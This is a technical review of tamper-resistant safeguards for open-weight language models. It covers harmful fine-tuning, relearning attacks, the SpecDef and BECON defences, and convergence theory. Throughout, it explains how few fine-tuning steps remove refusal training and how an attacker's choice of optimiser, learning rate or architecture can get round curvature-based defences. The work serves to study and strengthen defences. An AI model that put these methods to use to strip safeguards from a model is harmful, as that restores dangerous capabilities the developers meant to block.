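# How robust are tamper-resistant safeguards to an attacker's choice of optimiser and compute?

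## Open weights, fine-tuning and the condition number

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a change that a developer makes to an AI model before release so that later training does not easily restore harmful behaviour or knowledge. It is meant for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that make up a trained network) anyone can download and change. Researchers have proposed many such safeguards since 2022. In one family, the developer reshapes the model so that gradient descent, the standard training method, can take only tiny steps towards the harmful goal. How long this slows an attacker depends on what they can change, including the training algorithm (the optimiser), its step size, the model's architecture and the amount of computing.

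### What comes with the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the weights are public, anyone who runs a private copy can switch off the filters, nobody monitors that copy, and the release cannot be reversed. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

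The attacker can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train the finished model on a small set of new examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that parameter-efficient methods adapt a released model with a fraction of the compute needed to train one from scratch. The most common of these methods is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning applies the same procedure to harmful data to remove the model's safeguards.

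Fine-tuning removes refusal training very quickly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) traces this weakness to the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has refusal training, began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no such training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its replies to open with "I apologize, but I cannot". So a few opening tokens account for most of the visible difference between a model that refuses and one that does not. Fine-tuning changes the refusing model's predictions most at those tokens, because that is where they differ most from the harmful examples. Two training steps on 100 such examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers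 from 1.5% to 22.4%, and after six steps it was 87.9%.

Other work suggests that this is not limited to one model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that as few as ten adversarial examples are enough. It also reviews a theoretical account in which fine-tuned models return towards their behaviour after pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that even harmless training data can weaken refusals, so the damage need not be intended, and that small amounts of harmful data make it worse. Developers often test only the model they are about to release, and *TamperBench* (2026) notes that this can make its safeguards look better than they are.

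Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training because it aims to remove the knowledge itself. An attacker can try to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning, which is called a relearning attack. Casper and colleagues found that fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods, like the best refusal training, within dozens of steps. A likely reason is that many unlearning methods suppress or hide access to the knowledge but leave it in the weights, according to mechanistic studies cited in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026). Restoring access should take much less data than teaching the subject from scratch.

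### The promise and the threat model

Henderson and Mitchell (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training models to be difficult to adapt to harmful tasks but easy to adapt to useful ones. They called this task blocking, and the subtitle states the aim as "increasing the costs" of harmful use. Later researchers mostly call it model immunisation. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets four conditions for it. The model must resist harmful training, keep its ordinary abilities, and also resist training on harmful data that the defender never saw. If possible, honest users must still be able to fine-tune it for harmless tasks.

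Tamper resistance is only useful if the model keeps its ordinary abilities. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, observe that a developer could get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but this would make the model useless. They count a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on a safety measure after a broad range of strong attacks, and they judge this together with the model's remaining general ability. Their method, TAR, trains the model against simulated attackers, and they report that it holds for hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

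The usual threat model for tamper-resistant safeguards gives the attacker full access to the weights and a limited budget. The attacker can choose the data, loss, optimiser and learning rate, add or remove layers, and alter the weights before training starts. Li and colleagues stress that the defender knows none of these choices in advance and can do nothing more once the model is released.

The attacker's budget is capped because someone who can pay for a large part of pretraining could build a model with no safeguards, so protecting this one would achieve nothing. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes attackers who can train from scratch or distil the model, that is, train a new model to copy its outputs. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit, but Casper and colleagues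 point out that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An evaluation that stops at 500 steps therefore covers only a small part of the attacks the threat model allows.

Rosati and colleagues also distinguish two settings that call for different standards. In the "safety regime", nobody is trying to defeat the defence, but someone might remove the safeguards by accident. In the "security regime", motivated attackers with varying skill and money try to remove them. A defence could be worth having in the safety regime and still fail in the security regime.

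### Loss, curvature and a two-parameter example

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the training data. In harmful fine-tuning the data are harmful, so a low loss is what the attacker wants. The gradient records how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇f(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, f for the loss, ∇f for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. The gradient gives the slope only at the current point. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes along the step, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature in every direction. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and a problem with a large κ is called ill-conditioned.

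Two parameters are enough to show why this slows training. Take the loss

f(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

whose minimum is at x = 0, y = 0. Its curvature is 100 along x and 1 along y, so κ = 100. One step of gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − 100η) and y by (1 − η). With η = 1/100, x goes to zero at once, while y keeps 99% of its value and shrinks by 1% a step from then on. A hundredfold reduction in y requires 0.99^t = 0.01, which gives t = ln 100 / −ln 0.99, or about 458 steps.

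Too large a step makes training diverge along the steep direction. With η = 0.03, each step multiplies x by −2, so after ten steps x is 1,024 times as large as at the start. Nguyen and colleagues give the general condition that a step of gradient descent lowers the loss if η is below 2/σ_max, where σ_max is the largest curvature. In this example, the limit is 0.02. The best fixed learning rate for plain gradient descent is just under that, at 2/101, which roughly halves the number of steps, to about 230.

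If the steep curvature rises from 100 to 10,000 and the flat one stays at 1, the step size has to fall to about 1/10,000. Then y shrinks by 0.01% a step, and the same hundredfold reduction takes about 46,000 steps. The location of the minimum and the loss along y have not changed, but the defender has slowed the attacker's progress along y by making the other direction steeper.

Some defences, including that of Rosati and colleagues, use the smoothness constant L, an upper bound on the curvature, instead of κ. A larger L forces a smaller stable learning rate, and in their scheme the rate eventually becomes so small that the updates have no numerical effect. Raising L does not necessarily raise κ. If the defender multiplied both curvatures in the example by 100, L would rise a hundredfold but κ would stay at 100. The attacker would divide the learning rate by 100 and, in exact arithmetic,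 finish in the same 458 steps. To make plain gradient descent take more steps, the defender has to make the curvature more uneven.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turned this into a definition. They studied an attacker who freezes most of the model and trains only a linear classifier on the features it computes. In their terms a model is immunised if κ for the harmful task is much larger with the model's features than with the raw inputs, κ for the other task is no larger, and performance on that other task holds up. The case for the definition rests on a standard result for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with curvature above some positive number everywhere):

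‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²

where θ* is the minimum and θ_t the position after t steps. When κ is huge, the factor in brackets is almost 1 and the guaranteed progress per step almost nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that this guarantee is only an upper bound on the remaining distance, so progress can still be fast when κ is large. The two-parameter example shows this. Starting at x = 1, y = 1, where the loss is 50.5, one step with η = 1/100 cuts the loss by 99%, to about 0.49, although y barely moves. An attacker whose harmful skill lies along the steep direction is finished after that step, while one who needs the flat direction must take all 458 steps.

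### What the optimisers do

Hardly anyone fine-tunes a language model with the plain method above.

- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes each step cheap and somewhat noisy.
- Momentum adds a running average of past gradients to each step, so that movement in a consistent direction builds up.
- Adam, an adaptive optimiser, scales each parameter's step by the history of that parameter's gradients. AdamW is a common variant.
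- Curvature-aware optimisers use estimates of curvature, or the structure of the weight matrices, to shape the step. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the diagonal of the Hessian, and Muon evens out the update to each weight matrix across its directions.

On the quadratic, momentum reduces the number of steps to order √κ, and preconditioning (rescaling the gradient, or changing coordinates, so that curvature is more even) can remove the difficulty. Anyone proposing a defence that relies on κ therefore has to show that the attacker cannot use similar methods on a real network.

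### Measuring recovery

Most relearning experiments track the attacker's progress with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology (WMDP-Bio), chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled the questions with academics and technical consultants, as described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Publishing a test of truly dangerous knowledge would be dangerous, so the questions deal with precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Li, Pan and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues report 3,668, so scores from different papers may not be based on exactly the same set.

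Random guessing scores 25% on the test. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help a malicious user, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. An attack that raises a model's score from 25% to 60% has restored the proxy knowledge, but the test does not measure how much real danger returns with it.

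In their main language-model experiments, Rosati and colleagues count "steps to recovery" as the number of parameter updates until the model scores above 60% on WMDP-Bio or training diverges, whichever comes first, so a run can end without recovery. They average the count over three runs. They declare divergence when perplexity, a measure of prediction error, has doubled. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so doubling it means the loss has risen by ln 2, about 0.69.

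A small step count can thus indicate success for either side. An attacker who reaches a final score of 63% in 30 steps has succeeded quickly, whereas a run that diverges after ten steps leaves the attacker with a broken model, which is a success for the defender, at least against that attack. Some of their runs ended after 510 steps with a final score well below 60%. Those runs appear to have hit a limit, which would make 510 a lower bound on the number of steps needed.

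The 60% mark is well above the 48.2% that Llama-3.1-8B scored before any attack, with nothing unlearned, so "recovery" here means exceeding the ordinary model's score. Fine-tuning this undefended model to 60% took between 10 and 93 steps, depending on the learning rate. That range is the baseline for any claimed slowdown, and it is wide enough that results from a single learning rate can be misleading.

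Researchers usually measure refusals by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully after the attack. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Most researchers also report a test of general knowledge such as MMLU, which spans 57 subjects, to show that the defence has not badly damaged the model's general abilities.

### Impossible, slower, more expensive

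The word "resistant" covers three claims that need different evidence. The strongest is that the attack is impossible. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls this strong resistance, meaning that the model never passes a set threshold of harmfulness, however many steps the attacker takes. No finite number of experiments can prove this, and Casper and colleagues think it is unachievable in practice. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will remove any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make the process laborious.

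A weaker claim is that the attack takes more steps for a given optimiser, learning rate and dataset. Experiments can show this directly, but only for the settings tested.

Showing that an attack takes more steps does not show that it costs more, though the 2024 paper conflates the two claims. It measures "weak resistance" by the number of training steps an attacker needs to pass the threshold, then describes the result as a defence too expensive for the attacker's budget. But the compute per step varies. A curvature-aware optimiser may need fewer steps but more compute for each, and extra layers increase the compute per step but may reduce the number required. The step count for the best run also omits the other runs in a learning-rate search and the labour of collecting data and understanding the defence. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as separate measures,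 and they say it is unclear whether obtaining the training data is much of an obstacle.

An attack can still be quick after a large slowdown. If it takes one minute on an unprotected model, a hundredfold slowdown stretches it to an hour and forty minutes. An attacker can accept that delay or look for a way round it, and will presumably choose whichever takes fewer resources. The protection a defence provides therefore depends on the least demanding attack that works, which may need far fewer resources than the attack its designers timed.

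## Convergence theory: how bad conditioning can slow fine-tuning

Unlike a timed attack, a theorem could cover every attack of a given type, including untried ones. The theory so far deals mainly with gradient descent and similar optimisers. Zheng and colleagues analyse an attacker who trains a single linear layer, while Rosati and colleagues analyse one who trains the whole network. Nguyen and colleagues add the size of the gradient to the analysis. A lower bound on the number of steps an attacker must take would be most useful to a defender, but most published results are upper bounds, which are much less useful.

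### Making one task harder than another

The attack that Zheng and colleagues study, training only a linear classifier on a frozen feature extractor, is known as linear probing. In the theory the extractor is linear too, so it is just a square matrix θ that multiplies each input. With a squared-error loss, and leaving out a constant factor, the Hessian for the harmful task is

H_harm = θᵀ K_harm θ, with K_harm = Xᵀ X

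where each row of X is one harmful example. The matrix K_harm records how widely the harmful inputs spread in each direction. The pretraining task has a Hessian of the same form, θᵀ K_pre θ, with its own data but the same θ. The defender looks for a θ that makes the harmful Hessian ill-conditioned and the other one well-conditioned.

A two-feature example shows that such a θ can exist. Suppose the harmful inputs spread equally along both features, so that K_harm is diagonal with entries 1 and 1, and the pretraining inputs spread more along the second, so that K_pre is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. An extractor that shrinks the second feature tenfold divides the curvature along it by 100, so the pretraining curvatures become 1 and 1 and the harmful ones become 1 and 0.01. κ therefore falls from 100 to 1 for pretraining and rises from 1 to 100 for the harmful task, which makes this extractor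 immunised in the sense defined earlier.

Shrinking a feature tenfold loses no information, because a classifier can compensate with a weight ten times as large. Zheng and colleagues point out that any invertible θ leaves the best achievable pretraining loss unchanged. The same holds for the harmful task, so the attacker's minimum is as low as before.

The data limit how much worse the defender can make the conditioning of the harmful task than that of pretraining. If K_harm and K_pre are equal, the two Hessians are equal for every θ, so both tasks have the same κ. In general, κ for the harmful task can exceed κ for pretraining by at most a fixed factor, which is the largest ratio of harmful to pretraining spread in any direction divided by the smallest. This factor is 100 in the example, and the extractor above reaches it.

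Zheng and colleagues describe the limit in terms of the angles between the two datasets' main directions. If these directions line up perfectly, in order of size, no θ can maximise κ for one task and minimise it for the other. The limit applies only to reaching both extremes at once, so immunisation can still be possible with aligned data. If the harmful spreads were 1 and 4, for example, the two datasets would line up in this way, and the same extractor would still raise κ for the harmful task from 4 to 25.

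A more awkward limit is that K_harm contains the inputs but no labels. Two tasks with the same inputs and different labels have the same Hessian, so no extractor can make one ill-conditioned without doing the same to the other. Tasks are often harmful because of their answers rather than their questions, and the theory doesn't account for this.

The labels do determine where the minimum is, and so whether the attacker's error is along the steep direction or the flat one. In the example, one step is enough if the harmful labels depend only on the first feature, but the attack takes 458 steps, as in the earlier two-parameter example, if they depend only on the second.

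The guarantee behind the definition, with its factor of 1 − 1/κ per step, gives a hundredfold reduction in distance within 917 steps in both cases. It does prove that a well-conditioned problem converges quickly, so an attack that stays slow at the best learning rate must have a large κ. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call a large κ necessary but not sufficient for slow convergence.

To find a suitable θ in practice, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the pretraining loss. Both use the singular values of the Hessian. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and for a Hessian without negative curvature they are the curvatures themselves. The penalties are

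R_well = ½ (largest σ² − mean σ²)

R_ill = 2 / (mean σ² − smallest σ²)

Training applies R_well to the pretraining Hessian, which pulls the largest curvature down towards the average. It also applies R_ill to the harmful Hessian, and this penalty falls as the average curvature moves away from the smallest.

Both penalties differ from the condition number κ. For instance, doubling every singular value divides R_ill by four but leaves κ unchanged. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless prove that a small enough gradient step on R_ill always raises κ, provided the smallest singular value is unique. The gradient of R_ill has the same singular vectors as the matrix, so the step changes only the singular values, shrinking the smallest and increasing the rest by a common factor. By a similar argument, a step on R_well lowers κ. Both results also hold for steps on θ if the defender first multiplies the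 gradient by the inverse of the relevant K.

Each guarantee holds for one penalty on its own. Training adds three gradients, one for each penalty and one for the pretraining loss, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold when the gradients are combined. They balance the terms by tuning. They also test the method on deep image models, for which they have no proof.

### Raising the curvature of a whole network

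An attacker who can change every weight is harder to slow down. Rosati and colleagues begin with two textbook step counts. For gradient descent on a loss with smoothness constant L, the number of steps k to bring the size of the gradient down to ε is

k ≥ (L ‖θ_0 − θ*‖)² / ε²

where θ_0 is the released model and θ* the point the attacker is heading for. Nesterov's method, a refined form of momentum, does better on convex losses. To bring the loss within ε of its minimum, it takes

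k ≥ √(2L ‖θ_0 − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

From these formulas, and from the chance that training gets stuck, Rosati and colleagues derive three ways to delay an attacker. The first is to place the model in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and intractable to find, and noisy training can escape them. The second is to move the model far from θ*, which is no more promising because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks and earlier attempts to increase the distance failed. The remaining option is to increase L. They also consider flattening the loss but expect little from it, because lower curvature allows larger steps.

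The step counts in both formulas are sufficient to reach ε, but despite the "≥", the proofs don't show that they are necessary. Rosati and colleagues present them as the numbers of steps needed, and their appendix calls them lower bounds. However, each proof starts from an upper bound on what remains after k steps (the smallest gradient so far, or the excess loss) and solves for the k at which this bound falls to ε. An attacker who takes that many steps is certain to reach ε, but may reach it sooner.

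These formulas can give far more steps than are needed. Suppose we start at x = 1, y = 1 on the earlier loss ½(100x² + y²), with L = 100, where the gradient has size 100. The gradient-descent formula gives 20,000 steps to reduce the gradient's size to 1, but a single step with η = 1/100 reduces it to 0.99. For Nesterov's method and a target loss of 0.5, the formula gives 28 steps, but the first step lowers the loss to 0.49.

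As Rosati and colleagues say, no method that uses only gradients can improve on Nesterov's rate in general. This lower bound means that, for any such method, some smooth convex loss takes on the order of √L steps. Whether harmful fine-tuning of a particular model resembles that worst case is an empirical question. A large L means the attacker has no guarantee of quick success, but they may still succeed quickly.

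#### From one weight matrix to the Hessian

Even so, a defender who wants to raise L needs a practical way to control it, and nobody can compute the full Hessian of a model with billions of parameters. The main theorem in Rosati and colleagues bounds the Hessian's largest singular value from below by that of a single weight matrix, which is easy to compute and change.

For example, a network with three layers, one weight in each and no activation functions has the output f = θ₃θ₂θ₁x. The entry of f's Hessian for θ₁ and θ₃ is θ₂x, so θ₂ sets how strongly the effect of θ₁ on the output depends on θ₃. Multiplying θ₂ by 10,000 multiplies this entry by 10,000.

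With full matrices and activation functions, the corresponding block of the Hessian is a product P θ₂ᵀ Q. Here P contains the input and the slopes of the first activation function, and Q contains the slopes of the second. The proof then needs two facts about matrices. The largest singular value of a matrix is at least as large as that of any block inside it, so one block is enough. And for a product of three matrices,

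σ₁(H) ≥ σ_r(P) · σ₁(θ₂) · σ_s(Q) · cos a · cos b

where σ₁ is the largest singular value and r and s can be whichever positions make the right-hand side largest. The angles a and b measure how well the direction that θ₂ stretches most lines up with the directions that P and Q pass on.

Poor alignment makes the bound loose. Rosati and colleagues tested this numerically with random two-by-two matrices. When the matrices were aligned, the bound on their product matched the true value of 2.79. When they were at a right angle, the bound fell to zero, although the true value was still 2.53. For a small feed-forward network, averaged over 30 random seeds, the bound was 0.32 and the Hessian's largest singular value was 1.47. The bound held in every case they tested. Because σ₁(θ₂) is a factor in the bound, the defender can in principle overcome poor alignment by making σ₁(θ₂) large enough, unless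 one of the cosines is exactly zero.

The three-layer calculation concerns the curvature of the network's output, but the attacker's step size depends on the curvature of the loss. The chain rule splits the loss Hessian into two parts. The Gauss–Newton part depends on how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. The residual part is the curvature of the network's output multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The theorem controls only the residual part, which vanishes as the model learns to fit the harmful data because the slope goes to zero.

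Rosati and colleagues therefore assume that the model is still far from a good fit, which they consider a weak assumption for fine-tuning. The assumption is reasonable at the start of an attack, but the guarantee weakens as the attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues, who also estimate the curvature of a harmful loss, drop the residual part, which they say is often negligible. If they are right about language models, the theorem bounds the less important part of the curvature.

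#### SpecDef

Spectral deformation (SpecDef), the method Rosati and colleagues propose, enlarges part of a weight matrix and cancels the effect immediately afterwards, because the enlargement alone would wreck the model. It is a form of spectral reparameterisation, which rewrites a network's weights to change its curvature while keeping its outputs the same.

The defender picks a few layers and splits each weight matrix into its singular value decomposition, θ = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V the directions. They multiply the largest few singular values by a factor α, which gives a new Σ′ and a new matrix θ′ = UΣ′Vᵀ. Directly after it they insert an extra layer,

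θ_comp = U Σ (Σ′)⁻¹ Uᵀ

Multiplying the two gives θ_comp θ′ = UΣVᵀ = θ, so in exact arithmetic the model computes the same function as before. The correction has to be a separate layer because there is usually an activation function between one layer and the next, so a correction merged into the next layer would not cancel the change.

In the one-weight-per-layer network, SpecDef changes the middle weight to 10,000θ₂ and adds a new weight of 1/10,000 after it. The new weight cancels the inflation, so the second derivative with respect to θ₁ and θ₃ is unchanged. The inflation instead appears in the second derivative with respect to θ₁ and the new weight, which equals 10,000θ₃θ₂x.

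The procedure involves no training and takes less than 15 seconds on ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model. Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with α equal to the reciprocal of the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns. For many language models that rate is about 10⁻⁶, which would put α at a million, though much smaller values sufficed in several of their experiments. This is meant to leave the attacker with only learning rates that either make training diverge or have no effect.

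Whether this slows an attack again depends on where the error is. Suppose a layer has two separate channels, each with a weight of 1, an input of 1 and a squared-error loss. The curvature is 1 in both, and one step with η = 1 corrects any error. If SpecDef is then applied with α = 100 to the left channel only, that channel's weight becomes 100 and a new weight of 1/100 is added after it. The right channel gets a new weight of 1. The outputs don't change, but near a good fit the curvature is now about 10,000 on the left and 2 on the right, so the learning rate has to drop to about 1/10,000.

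An error in the right channel then shrinks by only 0.02% a step, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps. An error in the left channel still disappears, or nearly does, in one step. SpecDef raises κ here because it inflates one channel and leaves the other unchanged. Its default setting in the experiments likewise inflates only 25 singular values in each of five layers. The more an attack depends on directions that SpecDef did not inflate, the slower it should be.

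The example is also more favourable to SpecDef than the theorem is. All of its extra curvature is in the Gauss–Newton part, which remains when the model fits the data well. The theorem's restriction to a poor fit may therefore come from the proof more than from the method.

SpecDef and the method of Zheng and colleagues protect against different attackers. Rosati and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover linear regression, whose Hessian XᵀX contains no weight matrix. A linear probe is such a regression, and SpecDef leaves the model's final features unchanged, so an attacker who trains only a new linear layer on them faces the same curvature as before. More generally, the bound concerns the Hessian over all parameters and gives no assurance about attacks that train only some of them. Zheng and colleagues change the features, which slows the training of a linear probe, but their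 theory does not cover an attacker who also retrains the feature extractor.

The two methods also affect honest users differently. SpecDef obstructs training on any data, harmful or not, which Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation, whereas Zheng and colleagues include protecting a second task in their objective. SpecDef is also not meant to withstand an attacker who understands it. Rosati and colleagues prove that such an attacker can restore fast convergence, but only by making the model larger.

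### Bounds that include the gradient

None of these results identifies the directions an attacker needs. The gradient contains some of that information, since an error along a steep direction produces a large gradient and an equal error along a flat one produces a small gradient. Nguyen and colleagues therefore put the gradient into the bounds. They assume full-batch gradient descent and a loss whose curvature lies everywhere between two positive numbers, σ_min and σ_max. Writing G_t for the excess loss after t steps (the current loss minus its minimum), they prove that for κ > 2 and learning rates from 1/(κσ_max) up to 2/σ_max,

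G_t ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3t) G_0 − c Σ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t−1−i)) ‖∇f(θ_i)‖²

where c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²) and the sum runs from i = 0 to t − 1. A second version covers smaller learning rates. This is a lower bound on the loss that remains, which is the kind of statement a defender needs. The remaining loss is sure to stay high if κ is large and the gradients along the way are small.

The published formula starts the sum at i = 1, which omits the first gradient. This must be a slip, because the recursion in the proof includes that gradient. The bound also fails without it on the two-parameter loss. From x = 1, y = 1, one step with η = 1/100 reduces the loss from 50.5 to 0.49, but the published formula implies a loss of at least 49.

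With the first gradient included, the bound for that step is about −50. The loss cannot go below zero anyway, so the bound gives the defender no useful guarantee, which is appropriate when the attacker does finish quickly. The bound is informative when the attack starts from x = 0, y = 1, where all the error lies along the flat direction. It guarantees a loss of at least 0.475 after one step, and the true value is 0.490. But the bound falls much faster than the loss and turns negative after about 40 steps, when 45% of the loss still remains. So the theorem can prove that an attack starts slowly, at least in this example, but it accounts for only a small part of the 458 steps needed to reduce y a hundredfold.

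A cruder calculation with the same ingredients makes the logic easier to see. On a convex loss, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at most η‖∇f‖², which is less than 2‖∇f‖²/σ_max for learning rates in the permitted range. At those rates the gradient never grows from one step to the next. Removing an excess loss of G_0 therefore takes at least

σ_max G_0 / (2‖∇f(θ_0)‖²)

steps. This count is necessary, unlike those in Rosati and colleagues. For the flat start it is 25, and for the start at x = 1, y = 1 it is less than one.

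The formula also shows why the defender needs both a large σ_max, which keeps the steps short, and a small gradient, which limits what a short step achieves. Scaling the whole loss down would achieve nothing, since the attacker could raise the learning rate to match. Rosati and colleagues are similarly sceptical of flattening alone.

This result depends partly on the limit on the learning rate. The limit ensures that every step lowers the loss, whatever direction the gradient points in, but a larger step can sometimes lower it too. From x = 0, y = 1, a single step with η = 1 lands exactly on the minimum, because there is no error along the steep axis to magnify. The example is fragile, since continued training at that rate would multiply even the slightest error in x by 99 at every step. Still, it shows that even the necessary number of steps applies only to attackers who keep the learning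 rate within the stable range.

### How a small gradient can leave a large loss

A small gradient normally suggests that training is nearly finished. For a model that is supposed to resist harmful training, that would be the worst possible news. Nguyen and colleagues prove an inequality that shows when the alternative is possible:

½‖∇f‖² ≥ σ_min G

The gradient can be small while the excess loss G is large only if σ_min is tiny. For example, with an excess loss of 1 and a gradient of size 0.01, some direction must have a curvature of 0.00005 or less. Convexity also requires the minimum to be at least G/‖∇f‖ away, or 100 units in this case. The loss surface then resembles a long, almost level valley with the harmful solution at the far end.

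This is hard to reconcile with Rosati and colleagues, who gave up on using distance to slow fine-tuning because good solutions for most fine-tuning tasks lie close to the pretrained weights. If the loss is convex and the harmful solution is nearby, the gradient cannot be small while the loss is far above its minimum, so training cannot reach a plateau there.

Language models have non-convex losses, so the gradient can be close to zero at a high loss, near a saddle point or on a plateau, even when a much better point is nearby. Nguyen and colleagues plausibly argue that a small harmful gradient does not mean their model is near a harmful optimum, because they create the plateau at safety-aligned parameters. But without convexity, their bounds do not apply, and gradients can grow during training. The bounds depend on the gradients along the whole path, while the defender trains only the beginning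 of it, so an attacker may take a few slow steps off the plateau and then find a steep slope.

### The BECON objective

Nguyen and colleagues turn the theory into a training method called BECON, which minimises

L_align + λ₁ L_plateau + λ₂ min ‖g_k‖² − λ₃ max ‖g_k‖²

L_align is the ordinary loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers. For L_plateau, the defender takes a step of fixed length ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest and measures how much the loss falls. For small ρ, the fall is about ρ times the size of the gradient, so penalising the fall flattens the harmful loss around the released model. Examples whose losses change most under this step get the most weight.

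The last two terms stand in for the condition number, which takes too much computation to calculate for a language model. The defender splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the gradient g_k of each group. If the labels come from the model's own predictions, products of these gradients give an unbiased estimate of the Gauss–Newton matrix. Up to a constant, the largest squared gradient norm is a lower bound on the estimate's largest curvature. If the group gradients are linearly independent, the smallest squared norm is likewise an upper bound on its smallest non-zero curvature. BECON trains the model to increase the largest squared norm and decrease the smallest. With a finite-difference approximation, the two terms add only two backward passes per training step.

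These proxies differ somewhat from the theorem's κ. In the main experiments a batch normally holds 16 examples in groups of four, so the estimated matrix has at most four non-zero curvatures, for a model with millions of trainable parameters. The theorem's σ_min is the smallest curvature over all directions, which a few group gradients can hardly measure. Nguyen and colleagues also use the true harmful answers as labels, because sampling labels from the model would complicate the computation. This breaks the link to the Gauss–Newton matrix that the derivation relies on.

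It also means that g_k is the gradient an attacker would follow when training on that group. BECON's last term rewards increasing the largest of these gradients, while the plateau term penalises large harmful gradients. The two are compatible if the groups' gradients point in different directions and cancel in the average. An attacker whose data resemble a single group might then have a large gradient to follow even though the average is small. The weighting in the plateau term works against this, as do the coefficients, which are 5 for the plateau term and 0.1 for each curvature term in the main experiments.

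Nguyen and colleagues checked the proxies directly on Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for them to compute curvature for one LoRA module in the final block. During immunisation, σ_min fell and σ_max rose in that module, so κ increased as intended.

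## Optimiser theory: what preconditioning and momentum take away

Most of the bounds so far describe plain gradient descent, but an attacker can choose a better optimiser. On the quadratic ½(100x² + y²), where κ = 100, plain gradient descent at its best fixed learning rate needs about 230 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold. Tuned momentum needs a few dozen and Newton's method needs one. A defence based on conditioning can only work if an attacker on a real network cannot obtain the curvature information that Newton's method uses to finish in one step.

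### Momentum

Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η∇f(θ_t) + β(θ_t − θ_(t−1))

Along a flat direction successive gradients point the same way and add up. Along a steep one they alternate in sign and partly cancel, so a larger learning rate remains stable. With the best η and β for the quadratic, the error eventually shrinks at each step by a factor of

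(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)

compared with (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for plain gradient descent. For κ = 100 the momentum factor is 9/11, which gives about 23 steps for a hundredfold reduction. The true count is somewhat higher because momentum takes time to build up. Starting from rest, y needs 33 steps.

The defender has to square κ to cancel the attacker's gain from momentum. At κ = 10,000, tuned momentum multiplies the error by 99/101 each step, the same rate as plain gradient descent at κ = 100. Squaring κ may not be hard, since κ grew roughly as α² in the earlier two-channel example, where SpecDef inflated one channel by a factor α. The number of momentum steps would then still grow in proportion to α.

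### Preconditioning as a change of coordinates

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian:

θ_new = θ − H⁻¹∇f(θ)

On the quadratic, the gradient is (100x, y). Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the first entry by 100 and leaves the second unchanged, so the step is (x, y), and subtracting it from the current point gives the minimum.

Preconditioning replaces H with some other positive definite matrix P, usually a cheaper one. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, derives its effect from a change of coordinates. Let φ = P^(1/2) θ, and write the loss as a function of φ. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes P^(−1/2) ∇f and the Hessian becomes

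P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

A plain gradient step in φ, written in the original parameters, is θ_new = θ − ηP⁻¹∇f(θ). Preconditioned training therefore behaves like plain gradient descent on a loss with this new Hessian, and its speed depends on the new Hessian's κ. When P = H, the new Hessian is the identity matrix and κ = 1.

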